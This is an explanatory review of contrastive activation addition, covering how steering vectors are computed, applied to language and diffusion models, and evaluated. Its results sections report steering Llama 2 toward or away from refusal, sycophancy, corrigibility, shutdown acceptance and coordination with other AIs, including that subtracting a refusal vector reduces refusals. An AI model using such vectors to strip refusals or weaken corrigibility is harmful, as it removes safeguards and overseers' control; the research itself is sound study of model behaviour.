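# Contrastive activation addition in language models and image diffusion models

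## What are hidden activations, and what does it mean to steer them?

Activation steering controls a neural network by changing the numbers it computes as it runs. A language or image model passes its input through dozens of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers that goes to the next. These lists are the hidden activations. Steering changes the model's output by adding another list of numbers, called the steering vector, to them. For example, it can make a reply more flattering or make a face in a portrait smile. Contrastive activation addition computes its steering vector by averaging over many pairs of examples, one with the concept and one without. Researchers developed the method for language models and later applied it to image generators, where it can also alter pictures unrelated to the intended change.

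### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, as Barolo explains in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), and each has an embedding, a vector of hundreds to thousands of numbers. "Bank" starts with the same embedding in a sentence about a river as in one about money, and the model's layers then make the two vectors differ by mixing in information from the surrounding words.

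Attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token's current activation. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the first token receives the weighted sum of the value vectors. In "I deposited money at the bank", if "bank" gives "money" a high weight, attention adds much of the value vector of "money" to the activation of "bank". In models that generate text, a token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it. After attention, a small feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms each token's activation separately.

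Neither part overwrites what was there. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the work of layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′_ℓ)

where h is the residual stream and h′ is the stream after the attention output has gone in. The activation at layer 20 is thus the embedding plus everything that twenty layers have written on top of it. This is why steering is so easy to carry out. Adding a vector from outside is the operation that every layer performs anyway, and the later layers simply process the sum. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019 that served for much early steering work, the stream carries 1,600 numbers per token through 48 layers.

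After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again. Someone steering the model can add the vector in each run.

### From noise to a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, developers add varying amounts of random noise to captioned pictures, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. Generation starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, a sampling procedure removes some of it, and the result goes back into the network. Each pass is called a denoising step, and an ordinary model needs a few dozen. Most models work on a compressed representation of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

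The random seed fixes the starting noise, so the same seed, prompt and settings give the same picture. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, generated series of images from one seed and changed a single phrase of the prompt, for example from straight hair through wavy to coily, so that the images shared much of their layout, identity and background. Using the same seed also allows a fair comparison between steered and unsteered pictures. The point during denoising at which steering is applied may matter too. Butt and colleagues cite earlier work that used simple linear classifiers to recover depth, and the split between figure and background, from hidden activations well before denoising was complete.

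The U-Net, the older of the two denoising network designs relevant here, shrinks the image representation to a coarse grid and then expands it again. According to *Untwisting RoPE* (2026), its convolutions pick out local features, its self-attention relates parts of the image to one another, and its cross-attention brings in the prompt. Cross-attention follows the query, key and value scheme above, except that the queries come from locations in the image and the keys and values come from the text. For example, a region where a cat is forming can take in information from the word "cat". A separate text encoder produces the text vectors beforehand, and the U-Net doesn't change them.

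The diffusion transformer cuts the image representation into patches and treats them much as a language model treats tokens, with a residual stream for each patch. Butt and colleagues report that FLUX.1, a widely used model of this kind, divides a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image into 4,096 patches, each covering 16 by 16 pixels and carrying 3,072 numbers, and passes them through 57 blocks. A steering method could therefore change any of about 717 million numbers on the image side in every denoising step.

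Early diffusion transformers kept cross-attention, but most leading models have since moved to joint attention, according to *TIDE* (2026), following the design that *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) presented for Stable Diffusion 3. Joint attention puts text tokens and image patches into a single sequence, where each can attend to all the others. *EDiT* (2025) splits the operation into four parts: patches attending to patches, patches to prompt tokens, prompt tokens to patches, and prompt tokens to each other. Attention from patches to prompt tokens replaces the old cross-attention. Attention from prompt tokens to patches has no counterpart in the U-Net, and it makes the text vectors change from block to block along with the image. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) notes that text and image still keep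 separate residual streams. A steering method for these models therefore has to specify which stream it changes, and a change to one can reach the other at the next attention operation.

Classifier-free guidance is the usual way to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each denoising step the network runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler combines the two noise estimates:

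guided = empty + w × (prompted − empty)

When w is above 1, the sampler amplifies the difference the prompt made. Like steering, this involves scaling a difference and adding it, but it changes the network's output rather than its hidden activations. Because the sampler runs the network twice per step, an intervention may have to cover both runs.

Distilled models need less computation. Developers train a student network to produce in one to four steps roughly what its teacher produces in dozens. They can also train the effect of guidance into the student, which removes the second run that guidance otherwise requires. FLUX.1-schnell is a distilled model, and Butt and colleagues ran it with one step and with four. A one-step model is the simplest case for steering because there is only one pass in which to intervene and no later pass through which an error could spread.

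### Arithmetic with words and faces

The idea of adding and subtracting concepts is older than either kind of model. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that, in the word vectors learned by a small language model, a relation such as singular to plural corresponds to a roughly constant offset. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen". They tested this on 8,000 grammatical analogies of the form "see is to saw as return is to what?", taking the word nearest to the computed point as the answer. The best vectors got 39.6 percent right, while guessing gets a small fraction of one percent. Later results depended heavily on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one popular set of word vectors had a reported accuracy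 of 75 percent on analogy questions but scored below 30 percent on a larger benchmark.

Image researchers adopted this vector arithmetic two years after Mikolov and colleagues, well before anyone used it to steer a language model. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, used a generator that turns a random vector, called the latent vector, into a picture of a face. Adding and subtracting the latent vectors of single faces gave unstable results, but averaging the vectors of three examples per concept first made the results stable. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, scaled the averaging up to CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 celebrity photographs labeled for forty attributes such as eyeglasses or bangs. Their model had an encoder,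 which finds the latent vector for an existing photograph. For each attribute, they subtracted the mean latent vector of images without the attribute from the mean of images with it, then added the difference to the latent vectors of other faces. They warned that attributes that tend to occur together, like heavy makeup and lipstick, would cause problems.

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, had this problem with a "smile vector" computed in the same way. Subtracting it removed the smile but also made the face more masculine. By White's breakdown of the dataset, about 40 percent of the men and 53 percent of the women were smiling, so the average difference between smiling and unsmiling faces was partly a difference between women and men. Repeating some images to balance the groups fixed this. A blur vector had a similar problem. Subtracting it sharpened pictures but also brightened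 them, apparently because the people who labelled the photographs tended to mark dark ones as blurry. The dataset had no brightness label to balance against, so White blurred a large set of photographs by computer and subtracted the mean of the originals from the mean of the blurred copies. Each copy differed from its original only in blur, so the brightening disappeared. This is a clear early demonstration of why it helps to use contrast pairs, inputs that differ as far as possible only in whether the concept is present, though White did not call them that.

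### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each number in an activation. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is unproven. As Barez and colleagues formulate it, the hypothesis implies that adding a multiple of the direction to an activation changes the model's behaviour correspondingly, and that projecting an activation onto the direction measures approximately how strongly the concept is present. White had already tested this kind of measurement on faces, using the dot product of an attribute vector with an encoded photograph as a classifier. Over the forty attributes, it was right 86 percent of the time on average, against 87 percent for the best supervised network in the comparison. Many of the attributes are rare, which inflates accuracy, but the result suggests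 that one vector can both detect a property and change it.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the circle on which language models place the days of the week. The weak version is hard to refute, since any failure can count as an exception, and Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a specified model, layer, concept and dataset. They give an example from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to detect black and white pieces in the activations of a small model, itself trained on game records, reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99 percent on the same activations when the researchers redefined the concept as whether a piece belonged to the player to move or to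 the opponent.

The theory also has a gap. The proofs that concepts should form directions cover only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, but steering usually works best in the middle of the network. For image models, Butt and colleagues report that the intermediate stages of many visual concepts lie off the straight line between the extremes. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems right. Each steering vector therefore needs testing on the model and concept at hand.

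According to a related conjecture, superposition, a network stores many more concepts than an activation has numbers. If so, the concepts' directions cannot all be perpendicular, and a step along one is also a small step along others. Even with a good direction, we should then expect the geometry alone to cause some side effects, meaning any changes other than the intended one.

### What steering changes and what it leaves alone

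Prompting changes the input, and fine-tuning changes the weights, the learned parameters of the network. Steering changes neither, but alters the numbers the network computes between input and output. Fine-tuning affects every later use of the altered weights, while a steering vector has an effect only while it is being added. Unlike a prompt, the vector has a numerical strength that one can raise, lower or make negative. Making a vector by subtraction also takes little computation, because it needs only ordinary runs of the model, without the backward passes that training uses to adjust weights. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, whereas fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. They also combined steering with system prompts and with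 fine-tuning.

The face experiments changed a single latent vector, the input to the generator. Steering a language model means changing activations partway through a computation, at a chosen layer and for chosen tokens, and the model was not trained with such changes. The first attempts relied on optimisation. In 2020 the Plug and Play Language Model used a separate classifier to push activations towards a desired attribute, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to find each steering vector separately. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) dropped the search in *Activation Addition*, which cites the smile vectors as precedent, and instead subtracted the activations of one prompt from those of another. Panickssery and colleagues then averaged this difference over hundreds of prompt pairs.

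## How does contrastive activation addition find and add a direction?

A steering vector computed from a single pair of prompts is often noisy. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023, earlier titled *Activation Addition*), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues used pairs as short as "Love" and "Hate". They padded the two prompts to the same length, subtracted the activations position by position, multiplied the result by a chosen number and added it to the activations of the user's prompt, starting at the first token. The resulting vector includes the difference in sentiment between "Love" and "Hate", but also unrelated differences, such as the phrases each word appears in. According to Panickssery and colleagues, the technique did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts.

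Contrastive activation addition (CAA) uses hundreds of pairs, so such accidental differences tend to cancel out. It also adds its vector to the model's reply instead of the prompt. Many later papers cite Panickssery and colleagues as Rimsky and colleagues, because the 2024 conference version lists the first author's surname as Rimsky.

### From multiple-choice questions to a vector

Panickssery and colleagues made vectors for seven behaviours of Llama 2 Chat, a conversational model that Meta released in 2023. The behaviours included sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), refusal, hallucination and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Each behaviour had between 290 and 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Most came from evaluation sets that Anthropic had published, and GPT-4 wrote the ones for hallucination and refusal. One corrigibility question is whether the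 model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang. Option A is to consent and option B is to decline.

Each question yields two prompts. Both contain the question and both answer options, and they differ only in the answer letter at the end, which is a single token. The positive prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the negative prompt ends with the other letter. The researchers ran the model on both prompts and recorded the residual stream at the answer letter, at one layer. At any earlier position the difference between the two recordings would be exactly zero, because the prompts are identical up to the letter and tokens receive nothing from later ones.

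The steering vector is the average of the differences at the letter:

v = mean over all pairs of [a(prompt, positive) − a(prompt, negative)]

The term a(prompt, positive) is the activation at the chosen layer when the question ends with the letter that matches the behaviour, and a(prompt, negative) is the activation when the question ends with the other letter. The vector v has as many numbers as the activation, 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

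To check whether one answer letter is enough to steer whole replies, Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue writing after each letter. It typically went on to justify the answer it had been given. In one sycophancy question, a Sikh user asks whether living by the teachings of the Guru Granth Sahib is essential for spiritual fulfilment. After the letter for "yes", the model agreed completely, and after the other letter it pointed out that there are many spiritual paths. The activation at the letter therefore seems to hold much of what the model needs to continue in line with that answer.

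To steer, one adds the vector at the same layer while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

In this formula, h is the activation of a token at that layer, h′ is the activation that the next layer receives, and α is the steering strength. A positive α steers the model towards the behaviour, a negative α steers it away, and zero leaves it unchanged. Panickssery and colleagues apply the formula to every token after the user's prompt. Later tokens also attend to earlier steered tokens, so the effect can build up over a reply.

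*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) combines the two formulas into one expression, in which the user's input affects only h. The vector and its strength are the same whether the user asks for a recipe or for legal advice. Below, "plain CAA" means this version with a fixed vector and strength.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose that an activation has only two coordinates. The first measures the concept and the second stands for everything else. Three contrast pairs might look like this:

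| Pair | Positive | Negative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (5, 0) | (1, 1) | (4, −1) |
| Average | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |

The steering vector is v = (3, 0). The stray differences in the second coordinate, +1 in the second pair and −1 in the third, cancel. Activation Addition uses a single pair. With only the second pair, it would have produced the vector (3, 1), and steering would have changed something besides the concept.

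At α = 1, the vector moves the average negative example, (1, 1), to the average positive example, (4, 1). This holds for any set of examples. Starting from the same point, α = 0.5 gives (2.5, 1) and α = −1 gives (−2, 1), which has less of the concept than any of the examples. At α = 1, CAA shifts every activation by the same amount, so one that starts at (5, 0) moves to (8, 0), well past anything in the data.

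In the bottom row, subtracting the average negative from the average positive, (4, 1) − (1, 1), also gives (3, 0). *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) states the general rule that, for matched pairs with equal weights, the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Pairing the positives with different negatives would therefore leave v unchanged. Pairing helps only because it puts the same questions into both groups.

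Averaging also hides variation between pairs. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies steering to a network that generates particle-physics data, calls the difference of means the most common way to build a steering vector for language models. It also notes that individual pairs can respond strongly along a direction even when their responses cancel in the average. In the table, the second coordinate of v is zero, although two of the three pairs differ in it.

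### What pairing cancels and what it cannot

The two prompts in a pair share the question, its topic, the wording of both options and the chat formatting. Subtracting one activation from the other removes whatever these contribute equally to both. Averaging over many pairs then shrinks accidental differences, which vary in direction from pair to pair. If these differences are independent, their typical size in the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so 400 pairs leave about a twentieth of what a single pair would.

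Averaging does not shrink a difference that always accompanies the concept. Suppose the second coordinate of every positive in the table were higher by 2, making the positives (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 2). The differences would be (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 1), and v would be (3, 2). A thousand more pairs of the same kind would give the same result. White's smile vector, which also made faces more feminine, had this problem. Such a difference is a confound, and the only way to remove it at this stage is to change the examples.

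The answer letter is the most obvious confound in the Llama 2 method. If the positive answer were always A, every difference would contain "A minus B" along with the behaviour, and the vector would make the model more likely to answer A. Randomising the letters prevents this, because when A is the positive answer in half of the questions and B in the other half, the letter's contributions cancel in the average, like the +1 and −1 in the table.

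Panickssery and colleagues saw both effects when they plotted the activations in two dimensions. The points always formed separate groups for A and B. In datasets that captured the behaviour, the points also separated by whether the answer showed it, but only from about a third of the way through the network. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, this second separation appeared suddenly between layers 9 and 10. A plausible reason is that earlier layers have not yet linked the letter to the answer it stands for. In those layers, the difference within a pair would mostly reflect the letter, so the average over pairs with randomised letters would contain little information about either the letter or the behaviour.

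Randomisation has limits, however. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built CAA vectors for 40 datasets. They balanced the letters, as well as "Yes" and "No" where those were the options, but the vectors still worked better for some presentations than for others. Steering worked better on one corrigibility dataset when the positive answer was B, and on a dataset about whether the model knows it is a language model when the positive answer was A. Across datasets, steering tended somewhat to work better when the positive answer was "Yes", but there was no consistent preference between A and B.

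Tan and colleagues suspect that the vectors encode such spurious factors despite the balancing. They could, because balancing removes the letter completely only if its contribution is the same in every pair. Later layers might also respond unequally to a vector without these factors, so balancing the dataset does not guarantee balanced steering.

The content of the answers also introduces confounds. One refusal question asks how to plagiarise an essay without detection. One option offers a trick, and the other declines and stresses the importance of original work. Both options appear in both prompts, so their wording cancels, but the positive letter refers to the option with the moral advice. If most refusals in the dataset also give moral advice, the vector will contain some disapproval as well as refusal, and swapping letters cannot separate them. Separating them would require refusals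 without moral advice, or moral advice without a refusal.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately added a severe confound to their data to measure its effect on steering. For ten concepts, they built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90 percent of its examples from a single topic. They computed each concept's steering vector by subtracting the average over all concepts from the concept's own average. The steering score, on a scale that goes up to 2, fell from 0.565 with the natural data to 0.306 with the skewed data. The skewed vector was closely aligned with the topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 (1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). When the researchers removed the topic direction from the vector, the score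 recovered to 0.583.

That recovery is good evidence that the confound caused the damage. The test shows what pairing protects against, but its conditions were harsher than the Llama 2 method's, because the skew was extreme and no matching question on the negative side cancelled the topic. Xenos and colleagues also propose a correction for cases where nobody has labelled the confound. It keeps only the parts of the vector along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts, and it scored 0.543 with the skewed data.

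The choice of negative examples matters even without a confound. *The Geometry of Conceptors* distinguishes comparing opposites, such as positive and negative sentiment, from comparing presence and absence, such as positive sentiment and none. The Llama 2 pairs compare opposites, because the negative answer shows the opposite behaviour. If the negatives in the table represented the opposite of the concept and lay at (−1, 1) instead of (1, 1), v would be (5, 0). The direction is unchanged in this simple case, but the vector is two-thirds longer, and adding it at α = 1 would move a neutral activation from (1, 1) to (6, 1), beyond all the positive examples. In a real model, the two comparisons may also give different directions.

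### Choosing the layer

The formula doesn't specify which layer to add the vector to, so researchers try every layer. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector at each layer, added it at strengths of −1 and 1, and measured how much the model's answers shifted on 50 questions per behaviour that they had not used to make the vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, the effect was largest at and around layer 13 for all the behaviours. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the best layer was usually 14 or 15.

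They chose the layer using the same questions on which they then reported the effects, which can make the results look slightly better than they are. Tan and colleagues avoided this by using a tenth of each dataset to choose the layer and a separate half for the final test. They also chose layer 13 for the smaller Llama 2, and layer 21 for Qwen 1.5, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. When they repeated the search on the datasets where steering had worked worst, the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them, so a poor choice of layer does not explain those failures.

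It is less certain why the middle layers work best. The plots suggest that the concept is not yet available in the earliest layers, and another experiment suggests that adding the vector in the late layers comes too late to have much effect. Panickssery and colleagues took the vector from layer 13 and added it at other layers. It still worked, and at some earlier layers it worked even better, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model has already used the information by then. One can thus record the vector at one layer and add it at another, although most work uses the same layer for both.

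The best layer also depends on the concept. Turner and colleagues made a vector for the topic of weddings in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers. The vector was already effective at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and became less effective after that. It may work so early because a topic is closely tied to particular words, whereas sycophancy depends on the relation between a question and its answer.

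### Choosing the strength

Panickssery and colleagues fixed the layer first and then tried a range of strengths there. Falling quality set the upper limit, since both GPT-4 and human readers judged the replies to be worse at large strengths. Their published examples of free-form replies use strengths of 2 and −2. Xenos and colleagues searched for the best strength separately for each concept and, on most of their tests, counted only results where the fluency of the text and its relevance to the prompt both stayed above 85 percent.

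The same strength can have different effects at different layers, because activations grow as they pass through the network. The size of an activation is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In GPT-2-XL, the norm grows by about 4.5 percent per layer over most of the network, which compounds to nearly fivefold between layers 5 and 41. Attention and MLP layers rescale the activation to a standard size before they use it, so the effect of the added vector depends on its size relative to the activation.

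In the two-coordinate example, adding (3, 0) to (1, 1) gives (4, 1) and turns the activation by 31 degrees. If a later layer had activations five times as large, adding the same (3, 0) to (5, 5) would give (8, 5) and turn the activation by only 13 degrees.

Vectors recorded at later layers also tend to be longer, which offsets some of this. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their vectors to a common size across behaviours but kept the differences in size between layers. They acknowledge that using the same multipliers at every layer may have favoured some layers in their search. If an averaged difference keeps its natural length, a strength of 1 always covers the distance from the average negative to the average positive. Tan and colleagues see this as an advantage because a strength of 1 then has the same meaning at every layer and for every concept, though its effect on the output may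 still differ.

Strengths from different papers are even harder to compare, because a strength of 2 in one paper may be a stronger intervention than a strength of 10 in another. Turner and colleagues usually searched strengths between 3 and 20, using vectors from single pairs. Xenos and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 and then multiply it by a fraction of the norm of the activation of the token they are steering.

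*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the length of the vector, which is the size of the gap between positive and negative examples, and how strongly the steered replies showed each behaviour, even though a large gap looks like a sign of a well-defined concept. One possible reason is that a confound can make the vector longer. In the earlier example, the confounded vector (3, 2) is longer than the clean vector (3, 0) but works less well. To find out whether and how well a vector works, one has to measure its effect on the model's output.

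### Detecting a concept with the same vector

Like White's attribute vectors, a CAA vector can also detect its concept. An activation's score is its dot product with the vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. With v = (3, 0), the three positives in the table score 9, 12 and 15, and the negatives all score 3. A threshold of 7.5, halfway between the two averages, separates all the positives from the negatives. The second coordinate of an activation doesn't affect its score because the second coordinate of v is 0, so (1, 9) also scores 3.

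A confound makes detection less reliable, as well as steering. With the confounded vector (3, 2), the positives (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 2) score 15, 20 and 19, and the negatives score 5. The threshold, halfway between the two groups' average scores, is 11.5. An activation of (1, 5) has no more of the concept than the negatives do, but it scores 13 and is a false positive.

Panickssery and colleagues compared their vectors with the activations of individual tokens in Llama 2's replies. When a user asked for help hacking into a friend's Instagram account, the words "I cannot help" and "I strongly advise against" scored positive on the refusal vector, while the words describing the hacking scored negative. They also tested a vector for short-sightedness by asking the model whether it would prefer a small cake now or a larger one later. The model chose to wait, and its words about the larger cake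 scored negative. But the phrase "just a small one now" scored positive, although the model mentioned that option only to reject it. The score seems to depend more on what the words at that point are about than on what the model has decided. These are a few illustrative replies with no error rate, so they do not establish how reliably the score would detect a behavior.

Inference-time intervention, which predates CAA, steers only selected attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads, which apply the query, key and value scheme in parallel with separate weights. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) made LLaMA models more truthful by shifting the activations of a limited number of these heads. It selected them by how well a linear classifier could predict truthfulness from each head's activations. The shift runs from the average activation for false statements to the average for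 true ones. CAA uses the same kind of difference, but adds it to the residual stream and doesn't need to search for heads.

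## How well does it steer language models, and what else does it change?

In the 2023 experiments on Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector had the intended effect on six of the seven behaviours. The scores below are for the 13-billion-parameter model, which Panickssery and colleagues steered at layer 13. Each score is the average probability the model gave to the answer matching the behaviour on the 50 held-out questions. For the last two columns, the model also received a system prompt, a standing instruction to show the behaviour.

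| Behaviour | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength +1 | Prompt, strength 0 | Prompt, strength +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preference for short-term reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
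| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Steering worked well for corrigibility in both directions. It had little effect on sycophancy. Adding the sycophancy vector should have raised the score but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.60, though with 50 questions a difference that small could be chance. The name "survival instinct" is misleading, because the prompt for that behavior described the model as happy to be turned off, so a high score apparently means accepting shutdown.

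The prompt alone raised corrigibility to 0.79, slightly less than the vector alone, and the two together raised it to 0.93. Adding the vector increased the prompt's effect for five of the seven behaviours, all except sycophancy and refusal. For refusal, the prompt alone had already reached 0.95. Panickssery and colleagues tried several prompts but acknowledge that better ones may exist.

The researchers also combined steering with fine-tuning in the 7-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4 score free-form replies from 0 to 10. Corrigibility rose from 2.82 to 4.70 with the vector, to 6.49 with fine-tuning and to 7.28 with both. For three of the seven behaviours, the vector extended the effect of fine-tuning in both directions. Fine-tuning for sycophancy failed, with a score of 0.00. The vector raised the sycophancy score from 0.58 to 1.26, still near the bottom of the scale. The researchers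 did not optimise the fine-tuning settings, so the comparison probably favours steering.

Steering sometimes had a large effect on multiple-choice answers and little effect on free-form ones, or the reverse. Without fine-tuning, steering moved the smaller model's refusal score on multiple-choice questions between 0.42 and 0.89, but its free-form score stayed between 4.60 and 4.62. After fine-tuning against short-term reward, adding the vector for short-term reward raised the free-form score from 0.92 to 6.00, but the multiple-choice score only from 0.00 to 0.01.

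In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested the same seven behaviours on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, some newer and some older, and again got mixed results in free-form text. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy averaged 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusal, but adding it did not increase refusal. For hallucination, adding and subtracting the vector both raised the score, from 1.86 to about 2.08. Raj used 24 prompts per behaviour and a language-model judge, and did not check the judge's scores against human ratings.

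### Knowledge, reasoning and perplexity

Panickssery and colleagues used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to check whether steering damaged general abilities. They took ten questions per subject, reduced each to two options and averaged the probability the model assigned to the correct one. The unsteered 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.63. With each of the seven vectors added or subtracted, it scored between 0.57 and 0.65, which they considered no significant effect.

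Guessing between two options scores 0.50, however, so the model started only 0.13 above chance. In the worst case, subtracting the hallucination vector removed 0.06 of that margin, nearly half. With 570 questions, the test can reveal a broad loss of knowledge, since the sampling error would be about 2 percentage points if each answer were scored as right or wrong. For the ten questions in a single subject, it would be about 15 points, so the test could easily miss damage confined to law or chemistry. Each answer is also only one letter, so the test cannot show errors that build up over a long answer.

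For each combination of model, behaviour and steering direction, Raj considered only strengths that kept losses on MMLU and two other multiple-choice benchmarks of general ability within a limit. Raj picked the one with the largest effect and tested it on new questions. With a limit of 3 percentage points, 55 of the 56 combinations had a usable strength, and 40 of these both shifted the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of 1 point, only 24 had a usable strength and 9 met both conditions. Some of those failures may be due to statistical uncertainty, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit, and that interval is fairly wide with about 1,500 questions per benchmark.

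The strengths chosen under the 3-point limit still harmed other abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of multi-step math word problems, fell by 10.24 percentage points on average. Raj used only 64 of these problems, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, rose by 6.63 percent.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

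perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A 6.63 percent increase would raise the perplexity to about 10.7.

*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* also reports higher perplexity on almost all topics for Llama 3 8B, even at strength 1. But the test used answers written by the unsteered model. A model usually predicts its own answers better than an altered version of it does, so perplexity would tend to rise even if steering changed only the intended behavior. Raj's result on Wikipedia text is better evidence of damage because neither version of the model wrote that text.

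### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can have the opposite effect on some inputs even when it works on average. For each input, Tan and colleagues measured the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers at seven steering strengths, then fitted a line to those differences. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the intended answer less likely. In several of their 40 datasets, almost half of the inputs had negative slopes. For corrigibility, most slopes were close to a single high value, but for short-term reward they formed two separate clusters.

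In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that steering moved about a third of inputs the wrong way across 36 datasets in Llama 2 7B, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 percent between datasets. The concept and its examples seem to matter more than the model. When Tan and colleagues ranked the datasets by how well steering worked, the rankings for Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B had a correlation of 0.77, although the models differ in size, design and training.

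Vectors also work best on inputs like those that produced them. Tan and colleagues made vectors from ordinary prompts and applied them to prompts with an added instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. The vectors usually still worked, though somewhat less well on average. They tended to transfer worse when the instruction changed the unsteered model's behaviour more. This is a drawback because the method is meant to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

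Larger changes in the input weakened steering more. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* tested vectors made from multiple-choice questions on 540 new questions that imitated realistic requests. The vectors had worked on unused questions from the original dataset, but had no clear effect on the new ones. Language models produced both the questions and the scores, so this was not a test on real users. Raj found that sycophancy vectors lost part of their effect when moved between questions about politics and questions about language-processing research. Among the nine cases with a clear effect on the original topic, the median vector kept 46.5 percent of its effect on the other topic.

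Collecting more contrast pairs helps only up to a point. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* found that gains levelled off at around 80 to 100 pairs. Braun found that vectors from 150 pairs pointed in almost the same direction as vectors from 500, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 for most datasets. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the pairs, some with explicit instructions or five worked examples. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Every version steered at least 29 percent of inputs the wrong way.

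### Predicting reliability from the contrast pairs

Braun identified two measurements of the contrast pairs that predict how reliable the resulting vector will be. Both use only the activations recorded to make the vector.

Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the differences (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, −1) have cosine similarities of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.97 with their average, (3, 0). The differences (3, 4), (3, −4) and (3, 0) have the same average, but their cosine similarities with it are 0.60, 0.60 and 1.00. CAA would make the same vector from both sets, although that vector is a much poorer description of the second set.

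Separability measures how much the positive and negative activations overlap along the steering direction. Braun projects every activation onto that direction and calculates

d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(average of the two variances)

If the means are 4 and 1 and both variances are 1, d′ is 3 and the groups overlap little. If both variances are 9, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily, even though the steering vector is the same.

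Across the 36 datasets, higher values of either measurement were associated with larger steering effects and fewer inputs on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation in one 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions.

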